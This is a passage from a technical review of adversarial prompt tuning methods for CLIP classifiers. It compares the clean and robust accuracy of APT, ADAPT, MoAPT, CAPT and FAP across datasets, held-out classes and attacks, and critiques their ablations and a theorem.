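Much of the disagreement about clean accuracy comes from the choice of baseline. A general phrase is a weak baseline on datasets such as EuroSAT, where "a centered satellite photo of" describes the type of image. Li and colleagues also give results for dataset-specific templates, which average 32.3% clean and 10.3% robust accuracy. Compared with these templates, APT's gain in clean accuracy shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2, while its gain in robust accuracy stays at nearly two points.

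"TeCoA alone" appears to mean the general phrase, because the two baselines have identical scores on Caltech101, StanfordCars and SUN397, the three datasets whose own template is "a photo of a".

The next table compares APT with the dataset-specific templates in both experiments. Each number is a change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Clean, 100 images and 1 vector | Robust, 100 images and 1 vector | Clean, 16 images and 16 vectors | Robust, 16 images and 16 vectors |
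|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | +3.7 | +7.6 | −2.1 | +4.9 |
| Caltech101 | +0.9 | +2.9 | −1.4 | +1.8 |
| EuroSAT | −3.4 | +2.0 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| SUN397 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| UCF101 | −0.7 | +1.3 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Flowers102 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| StanfordCars | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Food101 | +2.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| FGVCAircraft | +0.1 | +0.3 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| DTD | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
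| Average | +0.2 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

Li and colleagues' context does better on both measures, as one would expect, because it was trained on about 200 images per learned parameter, compared with about two for the other context. A short context trained on a lot of data is less likely to fit peculiarities of ImageNet. But the two contexts differ in both length and amount of training data, so the results cannot show whether the extra images or the shorter context helped more.

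Some of the difference is unrelated to APT. Li and colleagues report 61.5% clean accuracy on OxfordPets, while Chen and colleagues report 66.3% with what appears to be the same template. That gap shifts a ten-dataset average by about half a point, nearly as much as some of the average gains under discussion.

OxfordPets also accounts for 42% of the total robustness gain in the first experiment and 57% in the second. Many of its classes are dog breeds that also appear in ImageNet, so they are not really new. On the other nine datasets, the average gain in robust accuracy is 1.2 points in one experiment and 0.4 in the other.

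The EuroSAT scores should carry little weight. EuroSAT has ten classes, so always giving the same answer would be right about 10% of the time. Robust accuracy is between 9% and 11% in both experiments, with and without APT, so a two-point change doesn't show that the model has learned anything about satellite images.

Yang and colleagues got a much worse result on EuroSAT with CAPT, their method for learning image and text prompts together. After training on ImageNet, CAPT improved both measures on the nine other datasets, but its robust accuracy on EuroSAT was 2.0%, compared with 11.0% for the TeCoA encoder alone. They attribute this to the large difference between satellite images and ImageNet. APT did not cause such a drop on EuroSAT, perhaps because a text context doesn't change the image vectors.

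### Held-out classes of the same dataset

The base-to-new test keeps the subject the same and changes the classes. For example, a context might be trained on half of the flower species in Flowers102 and then tested on the other half. Chen and colleagues trained APT on 16 images of each base class, using unified contexts of 16 vectors.

Only unified contexts can be tested on new classes, because class-specific contexts have no vectors for them. A user could reuse the context of a similar class or average all the contexts, but Li and colleagues treat class-specific contexts as inapplicable to new classes.

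Base and new classes differ in difficulty, so a drop from one to the other proves little by itself. The fair comparison is with the template on the same classes. These are the averages (%) over the eleven datasets:

| Classes and budget | Clean, template | Clean, APT | Robust, template | Robust, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4/255 | 44.51 | 58.62 | 14.62 | 27.40 |
| New, 4/255 | 42.16 | 30.13 | 16.14 | 10.96 |
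| Base, 1/255 | 54.38 | 71.45 | 40.07 | 55.30 |
| New, 1/255 | 55.57 | 43.97 | 41.64 | 31.68 |

At 4/255, APT's robust accuracy is 12.8 points higher than the template's on the base classes and 5.2 points lower on the new ones. Its clean accuracy is 14.1 points higher on the base classes and 12.0 points lower on the new ones. At 1/255, APT loses about twice as many points of robust accuracy on the new classes, because the template's robust accuracy is higher against this weaker attack.

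The next table lists the results for the new classes at 4/255, starting with the largest loss of robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean, template | Clean, APT | Robust, template | Robust, APT | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 30.85 | 11.95 | 22.36 | 5.33 | −17.0 |
| Caltech101 | 83.08 | 69.21 | 54.37 | 42.03 | −12.3 |
| DTD | 34.30 | 23.67 | 18.48 | 10.75 | −7.7 |
| OxfordPets | 82.10 | 73.04 | 29.25 | 23.21 | −6.0 |
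| Flowers102 | 38.94 | 19.65 | 10.28 | 4.75 | −5.5 |
| SUN397 | 45.36 | 30.08 | 10.84 | 6.97 | −3.9 |
| UCF101 | 44.67 | 25.15 | 9.73 | 5.90 | −3.8 |
| Food101 | 32.19 | 18.61 | 5.61 | 3.79 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | 44.95 | 38.56 | 13.67 | 12.47 | −1.2 |
| StanfordCars | 17.38 | 15.72 | 2.08 | 3.14 | +1.1 |
| FGVCAircraft | 9.96 | 5.82 | 0.90 | 2.22 | +1.3 |

Clean accuracy falls on all eleven datasets. Robust accuracy falls on nine, and the template's robust accuracy is near zero on the other two. At 1/255, both measures fall on every dataset.

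EuroSAT is the extreme case. APT more than doubled robust accuracy on its base classes, but on the new classes robust accuracy fell from 22.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy fell from 30.9% to 12.0%. There are five new classes, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The classifier does clearly worse than that on unmodified images, so it has learned directions that point the wrong way for these classes, much as in the artificial example where a shortcut reverses.

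Even without EuroSAT, the average loss of robust accuracy would still be four points. The loss also appears with other encoders and attacks. Across ten datasets, APT lowered robust accuracy on new classes by a relative 36% with a FARE ViT-B/32 and 19% with a TeCoA ViT-L/14. Under AutoAttack on the TeCoA ViT-B/32, the relative loss was 35%, almost the same as under PGD, so a weakness in PGD doesn't explain the loss.

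### Is it robustness that fails to carry over?

Much of the robustness lost on the new classes reflects lower clean accuracy. Under attack at 4/255, the template keeps 38% of its clean accuracy on these classes and APT keeps 36%. At 1/255, the template keeps 75% and APT keeps 72%. The learned context is therefore about as hard to attack as the template on images it classifies correctly. Its main problem is that it classifies fewer images from the new classes correctly even without an attack.

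EuroSAT is again different, with the share falling from 72% to 45%, so robustness drops well beyond what the loss in clean accuracy would explain. On DTD the share falls less, from 54% to 45%.

Learned contexts were already prone to overfitting before anyone trained them on adversarial images. Yang and colleagues point to CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp that makes the prompt depend on the image to reduce overfitting. A context trained on clean images of the base classes would therefore be a useful control. If it lost as much clean accuracy on the new classes as APT does, adversarial training would not be the main cause of the loss. Chen and colleagues do not report such a control.

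The test also keeps base and new classes in separate lists, and the model chooses only within one of them. A user who knew which list applied could switch back to the template for the new classes. In practice, the model often has to choose among old and new classes together, as when someone adds three species to an existing flower classifier. These results don't show how a learned context would perform in that case.

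### What the training curves show

Chen and colleagues tracked the losses during training on Caltech101. The loss on attacked images from the base classes fell or stayed stable, on both training and test images, but the loss on attacked test images from the new classes began to rise as training continued. The difference between the losses on attacked and clean images stayed almost constant for base classes and grew steadily for new ones. Chen and colleagues call this *robust generalization overfitting*.

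They also varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and the training length from 50 to 200 epochs. The difference in robust loss between base and new classes varied in size but appeared in all these settings, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain it.

In ordinary *robust overfitting*, by contrast, the training loss on attacked images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images of the same classes rises, because the model has learned its training images too closely. Chen and colleagues take this concept from 2020 work by Rice, Wong and Kolter. A developer can detect this overfitting by setting aside some images from each class, and stop training when the loss on those images rises.

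| | Ordinary robust overfitting | Robust generalization overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss on training images | falls | falls or stays stable |
| Robust loss on test images of the training classes | rises | falls or stays stable |
| Robust loss on images of new classes | not part of the definition | rises |
| Data that would reveal it | unused images | unused classes |

The usual validation set would not reveal robust generalization overfitting, because it contains the same classes as the training set. A developer who expects new classes would have to leave some classes out of training and track the loss on them.

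The widening difference in loss is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, but accuracy stays the same. For example, if a wrong class's lead in cosine similarity grows from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss rises from about 5 to about 10. Continued training could therefore double the loss on attacked images without adding any errors. This may be why the curves diverge steadily on Caltech101 even though APT keeps only a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack than the template does (61% compared with 65%).

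### Has the context learned the attack?

Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts. They argue that the context learns to recognise perturbation patterns that the attack produces on the base classes, and that these patterns don't help on other classes. They looked for such features in real CLIP vectors using DTD, the texture dataset. They kept both encoders and the template fixed, and used adversarial training on the base classes to learn a 512 by 512 matrix that extracts one component from each image vector. They then classified images using only that component, and again using only what remained after subtracting it. The table gives accuracy (%), with the template's scores for the complete vectors added from their main results.

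| Part of the image vector | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | 37.27 | 15.74 | 22.45 | 10.65 |
| Remainder | 19.93 | 9.78 | 30.56 | 14.98 |
| Complete vector | 32.87 | 16.09 | 34.30 | 18.48 |

The component that works best on the base classes works worst on the new ones, and the remainder does the opposite. This supports the idea that training on a few classes favours features that other classes don't share.

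The experiment does not support the more specific claim about attack patterns. Compared with the complete vector, the learned component improved clean accuracy on the base classes by 4.4 points but did not improve robust accuracy. The component therefore looks more like a set of features for telling the base textures apart than a defence against a particular attack. The experiment also changes the image vectors, which a text context can't do, so it is only indirect evidence about APT.

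A more direct test would attack the new classes with a method other than PGD. If the context had mainly learned PGD's patterns, it should fail differently against a different attack. The AutoAttack results show no sign of this, though AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD.

### Had CAPT reported this in 2024?

Yang and colleagues claimed in 2024 to be the first to investigate overfitting in adversarial prompt tuning. They argued that training on a small dataset makes the model overfit to the distribution of the adversarial images in that dataset, which lowers robustness on unseen data. Two years later, Chen and colleagues claimed to be the first to find robust generalization overfitting, without citing Yang and colleagues' paper.

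The claims are compatible, because the earlier paper raises the general problem but does not document this form of it. Yang and colleagues show no training curves and hold out no classes within a dataset. Their evidence is that CAPT, which keeps its predictions close to those of an unmodified CLIP, scores better than other methods after training, including on the ImageNet variants and other datasets. Those better scores could have other causes, since CAPT also learns image prompts and uses a different loss from APT.

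The base-to-new test with attacks also predates the 2026 paper, since Zhou and colleagues, who developed FAP, used it in 2024. Chen and colleagues additionally showed how the losses change during training and included a comparison on a robust encoder, in which APT performs worse than the template.

### Why does training on ImageNet do less harm?

A context learned on ImageNet slightly improves average robust accuracy on other datasets, while a context learned on half the classes of a narrow dataset often fails on the other half. No experiment isolates the reason, so the explanations here are inferences.

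The number of classes is one possible explanation. In the cross-dataset test, the context's 8,192 numbers have to separate 1,000 classes, or 499,500 pairs, using 16,000 images. On EuroSAT, a context of the same size has to separate five base classes, or ten pairs, using 80 images. Many directions will separate ten pairs, including some that depend on chance features of those images. Far fewer will separate all 499,500 pairs, and those are more likely to reflect something general.

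But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. SUN397 has about 200 base classes, more than any other dataset except ImageNet, and APT still lost 15.3 points of clean accuracy on the new classes. Variety may matter more, since SUN397's classes are all scenes, whereas ImageNet's include animals, tools and vehicles.

Another possible explanation is that TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to the template on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a context trained on ImageNet starts near a good solution and changes little. The template is poor for Flowers102 and EuroSAT, where training can greatly reduce the training loss by moving the text vectors a long way. Across the eleven datasets, larger robustness gains on base classes tended to accompany larger drops on new classes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which fits this explanation moderately well. Flowers102 is a partial exception,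 with the largest gain but only the fifth-largest drop.

This also affects how to interpret ImageNet's base-to-new result, because TeCoA had already trained the encoder on the classes that are new to the context. That may be why robust accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Clean accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, possibly because TeCoA had fitted the encoder to the text vectors that APT moved away from.

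Zhou and colleagues make a related argument about pre-training. When a dataset resembles what CLIP already handles well, prompt learning can focus on robustness. Otherwise, the model has to learn from a few attacked images both to recognise the classes and to resist attacks, which they consider too much to expect. EuroSAT is consistent with this argument, but Caltech101 is not. The template already recognises 83% of the images in Caltech101's new classes, yet APT lost 12 points of robust accuracy on them.

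The comparison between ImageNet and narrow datasets also mixes two tests. None of these papers tests a Flowers102 context on OxfordPets, for example, so it is unclear how a narrow context would do on other datasets. A cleaner experiment would train contexts on 5, 50 and 500 ImageNet classes, with the same total number of images, and test them all on the same held-out classes. Choosing the 50 classes once at random and once from dogs alone would show whether variety matters. Repeating the experiment with a FARE encoder, which was trained without text, would show how much the results depend on TeCoA being tuned to the template.

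## How can a context be trained to stay robust on unseen classes?

Keeping the context close to the hand-written template during training is the most effective method found so far. On new classes, this recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses, but the contexts still do slightly worse on average than the template. Other methods learn several contexts and mix them for each image, or learn vectors for the image encoder as well.

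### ADAPT: a target prompt and two decoys

Chen and colleagues blame the overfitting of learned contexts on shortcuts that separate only the training classes. Their method, ADAPT (Adversarial DisentAngled Prompt Tuning), is unrelated to the 2024 method of the same name for image models without text. ADAPT learns a *target prompt*, which the finished classifier uses, and a pool of *decoy prompts* meant to absorb the shortcuts. Each prompt has its own unified context of 16 vectors. The main experiments use two decoys.

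For class $i$, let $w_i$ be the text vector of the target prompt, $q_i$ that of a decoy and $h_i$ that of the template. Every iteration starts as in APT, with three steps of PGD against the current target prompt. ADAPT then picks one decoy at random and updates it to lower

$$L(x', q, y) + \alpha \cos(q, h)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $L$ the cross-entropy. The first term trains the decoy to classify the attacked images. The second pushes its text vectors away from the template's, which Chen and colleagues treat as an anchor for general meaning. Finally, ADAPT updates the target prompt to lower

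$$L(x', w, y) + \beta \, \| w - h \|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar{w}, \bar{q})$$

The $\beta$ term keeps the target close to the template. The $\lambda$ term is zero when $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{q}$, the averages of the text vectors over all classes, are at right angles. ADAPT treats $\bar{q}$ as a constant in this update, so the decoy does not change.

The weights are $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so the last term can add at most 0.05 to the loss. The effect of the tie to the template is harder to judge, because the formula sums over 512 coordinates while the code probably averages over them. Moving a text vector by a distance of 0.1 could add up to 68 to the loss with a sum, far more than the cross-entropy, but only up to about 0.13 with an average.

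ADAPT discards the decoys after training, so classifying an image takes 1.72 milliseconds, compared with 1.70 for APT. Training takes more time and memory because the text encoder must also process every class name with the decoy's context. On ImageNet's base classes, training time rose from 5.8 to 9.7 hours and memory from 11,454 to 27,470 MB. On DTD, which has far fewer classes, memory rose only from 2,394 to 2,810 MB.

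The idea works in the two-dimensional example with a reversed shortcut because the decoy aligns with the shortcut coordinate, and the only direction at right angles to it is the useful one. But CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so the vectors at right angles to two decoys still span 510 dimensions, which may also contain shortcuts.

Using averages weakens the constraint further. Adding the same vector to all the text vectors changes their average but, apart from the rescaling to length 1, doesn't change the differences between them, which determine CLIP's answers. The target prompt could satisfy the $\lambda$ term this way and still separate the classes by the same shortcut as the decoy.

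### How much does ADAPT recover?

The table gives average clean and robust accuracy (%) on new classes, with 16 training images per base class and a 100-step PGD attack.

| Encoder and budget | Template | APT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 42.16 / 16.14 | 30.13 / 10.96 | 38.98 / 15.65 |
| TeCoA ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 55.57 / 41.64 | 43.97 / 31.68 | 51.03 / 38.03 |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 54.09 / 40.04 | 44.68 / 32.47 | 50.26 / 38.01 |
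| FARE ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 51.84 / 20.95 | 40.20 / 13.49 | 48.32 / 20.31 |

In the first row, APT is less accurate than the template, and ADAPT closes about three quarters of that gap in clean accuracy and nine tenths of it in robust accuracy. On the base classes, ADAPT does at least as well as APT, with 60.0% clean and 27.5% robust accuracy compared with 58.6% and 27.4%.

ADAPT still scores below the template in all four rows, by 3.2 to 4.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 to 3.6 points in robust accuracy. The scores in the last two rows, which cover ten datasets, may be too low by the same factor for every method, but that would not change the ranking. Chen and colleagues also improved on APT with OpenCLIP, raising clean accuracy from 39.1% to 47.1% and robust accuracy from 13.7% to 19.1%, but they did not report a template score.

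EuroSAT makes ADAPT's average look better than its typical result. On EuroSAT's new classes, ADAPT's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 26.6%, compared with 22.4% for the template and 5.3% for APT. Without EuroSAT, ADAPT's average shortfall against the template would grow from 3.2 to 4.7 points of clean accuracy and from 0.5 to 1.0 points of robust accuracy. On Flowers102's new classes, ADAPT's clean accuracy is 24.2%, compared with 38.9% for the template.

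Using APT's context for the base classes and the template for the new ones does slightly better than ADAPT in this test. Chen and colleagues summarise their results with the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy on base and new classes. At 4/255, this combination would score 28.7, compared with 28.1 for ADAPT. ADAPT would be more useful where base and new classes share one list, but they did not test that case.

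The choice of method matters less when the context is trained on ImageNet. On the ten other datasets, ADAPT averages 32.4% clean accuracy, between APT's 31.5% and the template's 33.0%. Its robust accuracy averages 11.7%, the same as APT's and slightly above the template's 10.9%.

### Which part of ADAPT helps?

Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured average accuracy (%) at 4/255.

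| Version | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| Without the tie to the template | 58.34 | 27.37 | 34.14 | 12.54 |
| Without the right-angle term | 60.19 | 27.56 | 37.52 | 13.16 |
| Without the decoy pool | 59.95 | 27.55 | 36.43 | 14.75 |
| Without pushing decoys from the template | 59.80 | 27.49 | 38.25 | 14.99 |
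| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |

Removing the tie to the template lowers accuracy on new classes the most, by 4.8 points for clean accuracy and 3.1 points for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on the base classes used for training hardly changes in any version, so staying near the template does little harm there, at least at this strength.

It is less certain that the decoys help. They affect the target prompt only through the right-angle term, because the attack uses the target prompt alone. Removing all the decoys should therefore have exactly the same effect on the target's training as removing that term. Yet the two versions' scores on new classes differ by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy. If "without the decoy pool" means no decoys at all, differences of this size can arise by chance, and the decoys' apparent benefit of 0.9 to 2.5 points of robust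 accuracy is not much larger. The comparison is sound if the phrase means one decoy instead of two. The results are reported without standard deviations, so they can't establish whether the decoys help.

Chen and colleagues also varied the settings. Adding a second decoy helped, but adding more did not, and weak ties to the template lowered the scores substantially. They chose the best values using the same base and new classes as the main results, so those results may be slightly too high. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the method also improved on APT with other encoders and at 1/255.

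During training, the tie covers only the names of the base classes, so new classes benefit indirectly, through the shared context. A user could probably strengthen the tie without more images by adding thousands of other class names to the penalty, which needs only text. This would require more computation in the text encoder, and none of these papers includes this experiment.

### What does the theorem guarantee?

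Chen and colleagues support ADAPT with a theorem about new classes. It assumes that CLIP's space splits into orthogonal semantic and shortcut subspaces, and that the template's text vectors lie entirely in the semantic one. The shortcut part of any image vector has length at most $B$. With probability at least $1 - \zeta$, the template's score gap for an image is at least $\gamma$ against every rival class.

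Let $a$ be the largest distance between a target text vector and the template's vector for the same class. Let $b$ be the length of the largest component that any target text vector has in the shortcut subspace. The theorem states that if

$$\gamma > 2a + 2Bb$$

then the target prompt's error rate on new classes is at most $\zeta$, however the shortcut part of the images changes.

The template meets this condition trivially. Its distance from itself is zero and, by assumption, it has no shortcut component, so $a = b = 0$ and the condition reduces to $\gamma > 0$. Its error rate is therefore also at most $\zeta$. The theorem gives a condition under which training preserves this bound, but no reason to expect training to improve on the template.

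The decoys turn out to be unnecessary for the proof as well. Let $u$ be the image vector, scaled to length 1. The target prompt's score gap is

$$\langle u, w_y - w_c \rangle = \langle u, h_y - h_c \rangle + \langle u, (w_y - h_y) - (w_c - h_c) \rangle \geq \gamma - 2a$$

The first term on the right is the template's gap, which is at least $\gamma$. The second is at least $-2a$, because each text vector has moved by at most $a$. The right side is therefore positive whenever $\gamma > 2a$, a condition that doesn't depend on the shortcut component $b$. The theorem supports the tie to the template but not the right-angle term.

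Even the simpler condition is strict. If the template's lead over the nearest rival is 0.05, each text vector must move by less than 0.025, an angle of about 1.4 degrees. The guaranteed accuracy also can't exceed the template's accuracy on the same images, and the template averages 42.2% on unmodified images of new classes.

Chen and colleagues' experiment on DTD image vectors contradicts the assumption that the template has no shortcut component. The template classified 37.3% of base images correctly using only the learned component, which stands in for the shortcut part. If that assumption were true, every class would have scored zero, and accuracy would have been no better than guessing among 24 classes. However, the learned component only approximates a shortcut subspace, and Chen and colleagues call the split an analytical abstraction.

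### Stronger attacks on new classes

ADAPT also outperforms APT under attacks other than PGD. The table gives average robust accuracy (%) on the new classes of ten datasets at 4/255.

| Context | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 14.90 | 14.59 | 13.18 |
| APT | 9.83 | 9.45 | 8.56 |
| ADAPT | 14.41 | 13.64 | 12.59 |

Going from PGD to AutoAttack lowers each of the three scores by 12% to 13% of its PGD value. Their order stays the same, with the template first.

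Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that uses the decoys. For each wrong class, it measures how close the class comes to the correct one under the target prompt and how well it matches the shortcuts in the decoys. It picks the three most promising wrong classes, runs PGD towards each and keeps the image that shrinks the score gap most. Under this attack, ADAPT's robust accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 27.5% to 23.6% on base classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on new ones.

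On new classes this is a relative drop of 13%, about the same as under AutoAttack, which has no access to the decoys. The extra damage may come from aiming at three specific classes. Testing a version that chose its three classes from the target prompt alone would show whether the decoys add anything. They may well add little, because the attacker can already compute the exact gradient of the deployed classifier, which doesn't contain them. Chen and colleagues did not run this attack on APT or the template, so it can't be used to compare the methods.

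### MoAPT: a different mixture for each image

APT uses one text vector per class, which has to fit every attacked image of that class. Attacks can push two pictures of a dog in different directions, so a text vector that fits one may fit the other poorly. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single prompt therefore overfits, and that several prompts cover the attacked images better.

Zhao and colleagues first compared using several prompts with using one longer prompt on five datasets, keeping the number of learned parameters the same. Two prompts of 16 vectors were 3.9 points more robust than one prompt of 32, and four prompts of 16 were 4.3 points more robust than one of 64. Clean accuracy was also 4.6 and 6.4 points higher. They think long prompts are harder to optimise, which fits the small gains Li and colleagues found from lengthening APT's context.

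Their method, MoAPT (also called AMPT), learns up to eight prompts and a small network, the *router*, that decides how to mix them. The router has two fully connected layers. It takes the image vector $f(x)$ and produces one weight per prompt:

$$\omega(x) = \text{softmax}\left( r(f(x)) / 0.7 \right), \qquad w_i(x) = \sum_{k} \omega_k(x) \, w_i^{(k)}$$

Here $r$ is the router and $w_i^{(k)}$ is the text vector of class $i$ from prompt $k$. If the weights for a picture are 0.7 and 0.3, the vector for "dog" is 0.7 times the first prompt's "dog" vector plus 0.3 times the second's, and the vector for "wolf" is mixed in the same proportions. MoAPT trains the prompts and the router jointly, using APT's three-step attack. The attacker has access to the prompts and the router in both training and testing.

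The router makes the text vectors depend on the image, so the classifier is no longer linear and could in principle be more robust than the best linear layer. If the weights were the same for every image, the mixture would reduce to one fixed vector per class, which a linear layer could reproduce. The router also lets an attacker change the weights as well as the image vector by altering the image.

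The eight unified contexts of 16 vectors have 65,536 parameters, eight times as many as APT's. On ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars, Zhao and colleagues use three contexts, or 24,576 parameters, to save computation. The router's parameter count depends on the width of its hidden layer, which they do not state. A width of 128 would add about 67,000 parameters. Each extra prompt needs another pass through the text encoder during training, but a deployed model can store the separate text vectors and only has to mix them for each image.

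The table gives average accuracies (%) over the eleven datasets at 4/255, using the TeCoA ViT-B/32 encoder.

| Training data and context | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 images per class, unified | APT | 51.06 | 20.26 | 15.67 |
| | MoAPT | 51.84 | 20.94 | 16.54 |
| All images, unified | APT | 54.88 | 23.69 | 19.58 |
| | MoAPT | 56.62 | 25.85 | 21.16 |
| All images, class-specific | APT | 59.43 | 27.05 | 22.49 |
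| | MoAPT | 58.39 | 27.32 | 22.72 |

MoAPT's largest reported gain over APT under PGD is 2.2 points, with unified contexts and all images, but this is probably about twice the true gain. More than half of it comes from EuroSAT, where APT reportedly scores 24.5% under PGD and 29.8% under AutoAttack, although it should score lower under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Li and colleagues' own average for APT in this setting is 24.8%, which would reduce the gain to 1.1 points. With class-specific contexts, MoAPT adds only 0.3 points of PGD robustness and loses a point of clean accuracy.

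In an ablation on Caltech101, one prompt reached 56.8% robust accuracy, eight prompts with equal weights reached 59.2%, and eight with the router reached 60.1%. Three prompts with the router already reached 59.6%, so most of the gain comes from having a few prompts. But the full gain of 3.3 points is much larger than in the main results, where MoAPT gains only 0.9 points on the same dataset with 16 images per class. Zhao and colleagues describe the ablation as using class-specific contexts, yet its one-prompt score is identical to APT's score with a unified context, so the ablation may compare two types of context.

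They also prove that optimised weights give a lower expected error than equal weights. The proof lowers each prompt's weight according to its error on the given image. This requires the correct label, which a router does not have at test time. The proof also averages the prompts' errors, whereas MoAPT averages their text vectors, and the error of an average vector can be higher or lower than the average error.

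MoAPT scores higher than APT on unseen classes but still far below the template. Zhao and colleagues trained both methods on all Caltech101 training images and tested them on nine other datasets. The template row is the average of their reported scores on the same nine datasets.

| Context | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 27.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| APT | 14.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| MoAPT | 18.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

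The template's AutoAttack average is probably too high, because it includes a DTD score of 20.5% under AutoAttack and only 11.2% under PGD.

EuroSAT accounts for 70% of MoAPT's gain over APT under PGD, but MoAPT scores 10.7% there, about chance level. The average gain on the other eight datasets is half a point.

Caltech101 covers many kinds of everyday objects, but the context APT trained on it had roughly half the template's clean and robust accuracy on other datasets. Variety among the training classes alone therefore doesn't explain why contexts trained on ImageNet transfer better.

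### What do image-side parameters add?

On a standard encoder, most of the robustness comes from adding image prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained several kinds of prompt on 16 images per class and attacked them with 100-step PGD at 1/255. Text-only contexts averaged 6.4% robust accuracy, while their method, FAP, which learns both image and text prompts, reached 34.6%. Two baselines that also learn both but use the same cross-entropy loss as the text-only version reached 30.8% and 33.0%, so FAP's different loss explains only a small part of its lead over text-only contexts. FAP has about 420,000 learned parameters, about 50 times as many as a unified APT context.

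On robust encoders the difference is much smaller. Chen and colleagues tested FAP there and built a version of ADAPT with image prompts, ADAPT-M. These are the average clean and robust accuracies (%) on new classes:

| Encoder and budget | Template | FAP | ADAPT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 42.16 / 16.14 | 39.77 / 16.17 | 41.39 / 17.76 |
| TeCoA ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 55.57 / 41.64 | 56.62 / 43.34 | 61.21 / 45.89 |
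| TeCoA ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 54.09 / 40.04 | 50.81 / 38.78 | 54.21 / 40.83 |
| FARE ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 51.84 / 20.95 | 45.36 / 22.35 | 50.41 / 25.74 |

ADAPT-M is more robust than the template in every row, which text-only ADAPT never achieves. This is probably because image prompts can reduce how far an attack moves the image vector, which can help with any class. The advantage shrinks under AutoAttack. On the new classes of ten datasets with the TeCoA ViT-B/32 at 4/255, ADAPT-M scores 13.8%, the template 13.2% and FAP 12.2%.

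CAPT, by Yang and colleagues, ties the model to an unmodified CLIP through its predictions instead of its text vectors. It learns 16 vectors in each of the first nine layers of both encoders. Its loss adds two KL terms to the cross-entropy on clean images. One compares the predictions for attacked images with the tuned model's own predictions for clean images, and the other compares them with the frozen CLIP's. The frozen model's share of the weight is

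$$\alpha_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{e^{L_{\text{frozen}}}}{e^{L_{\text{frozen}}} + e^{L_{\text{tuned}}}}$$

where both losses are cross-entropies on clean images. Yang and colleagues want to favour the more reliable model, but the formula does the opposite. If the frozen model's loss is 3 and the tuned model's is 1, the frozen model gets 88% of the weight.

The tie to the frozen model still seems to help. After training on ImageNet at 4/255, CAPT averaged 19.7% robust accuracy on the ten other datasets, compared with 17.5% without the frozen model and 12.1% for APT. Clean accuracy was 48.7%, 48.0% and 32.5%, respectively. Most of the improvement over APT therefore came from the image prompts and the clean term in the loss.

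These scores need confirmation. With 16 ImageNet images per class, CAPT reports 61.0% clean and 21.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues measured 40.3% and 12.1% for FAP with the same number of images, the same budget and nominally the same TeCoA encoder. CAPT's clean accuracy is close to the 62.1% that Zhou and colleagues report for a standard ViT-B/32. It is unclear how prompts alone could restore so much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial fine-tuning.
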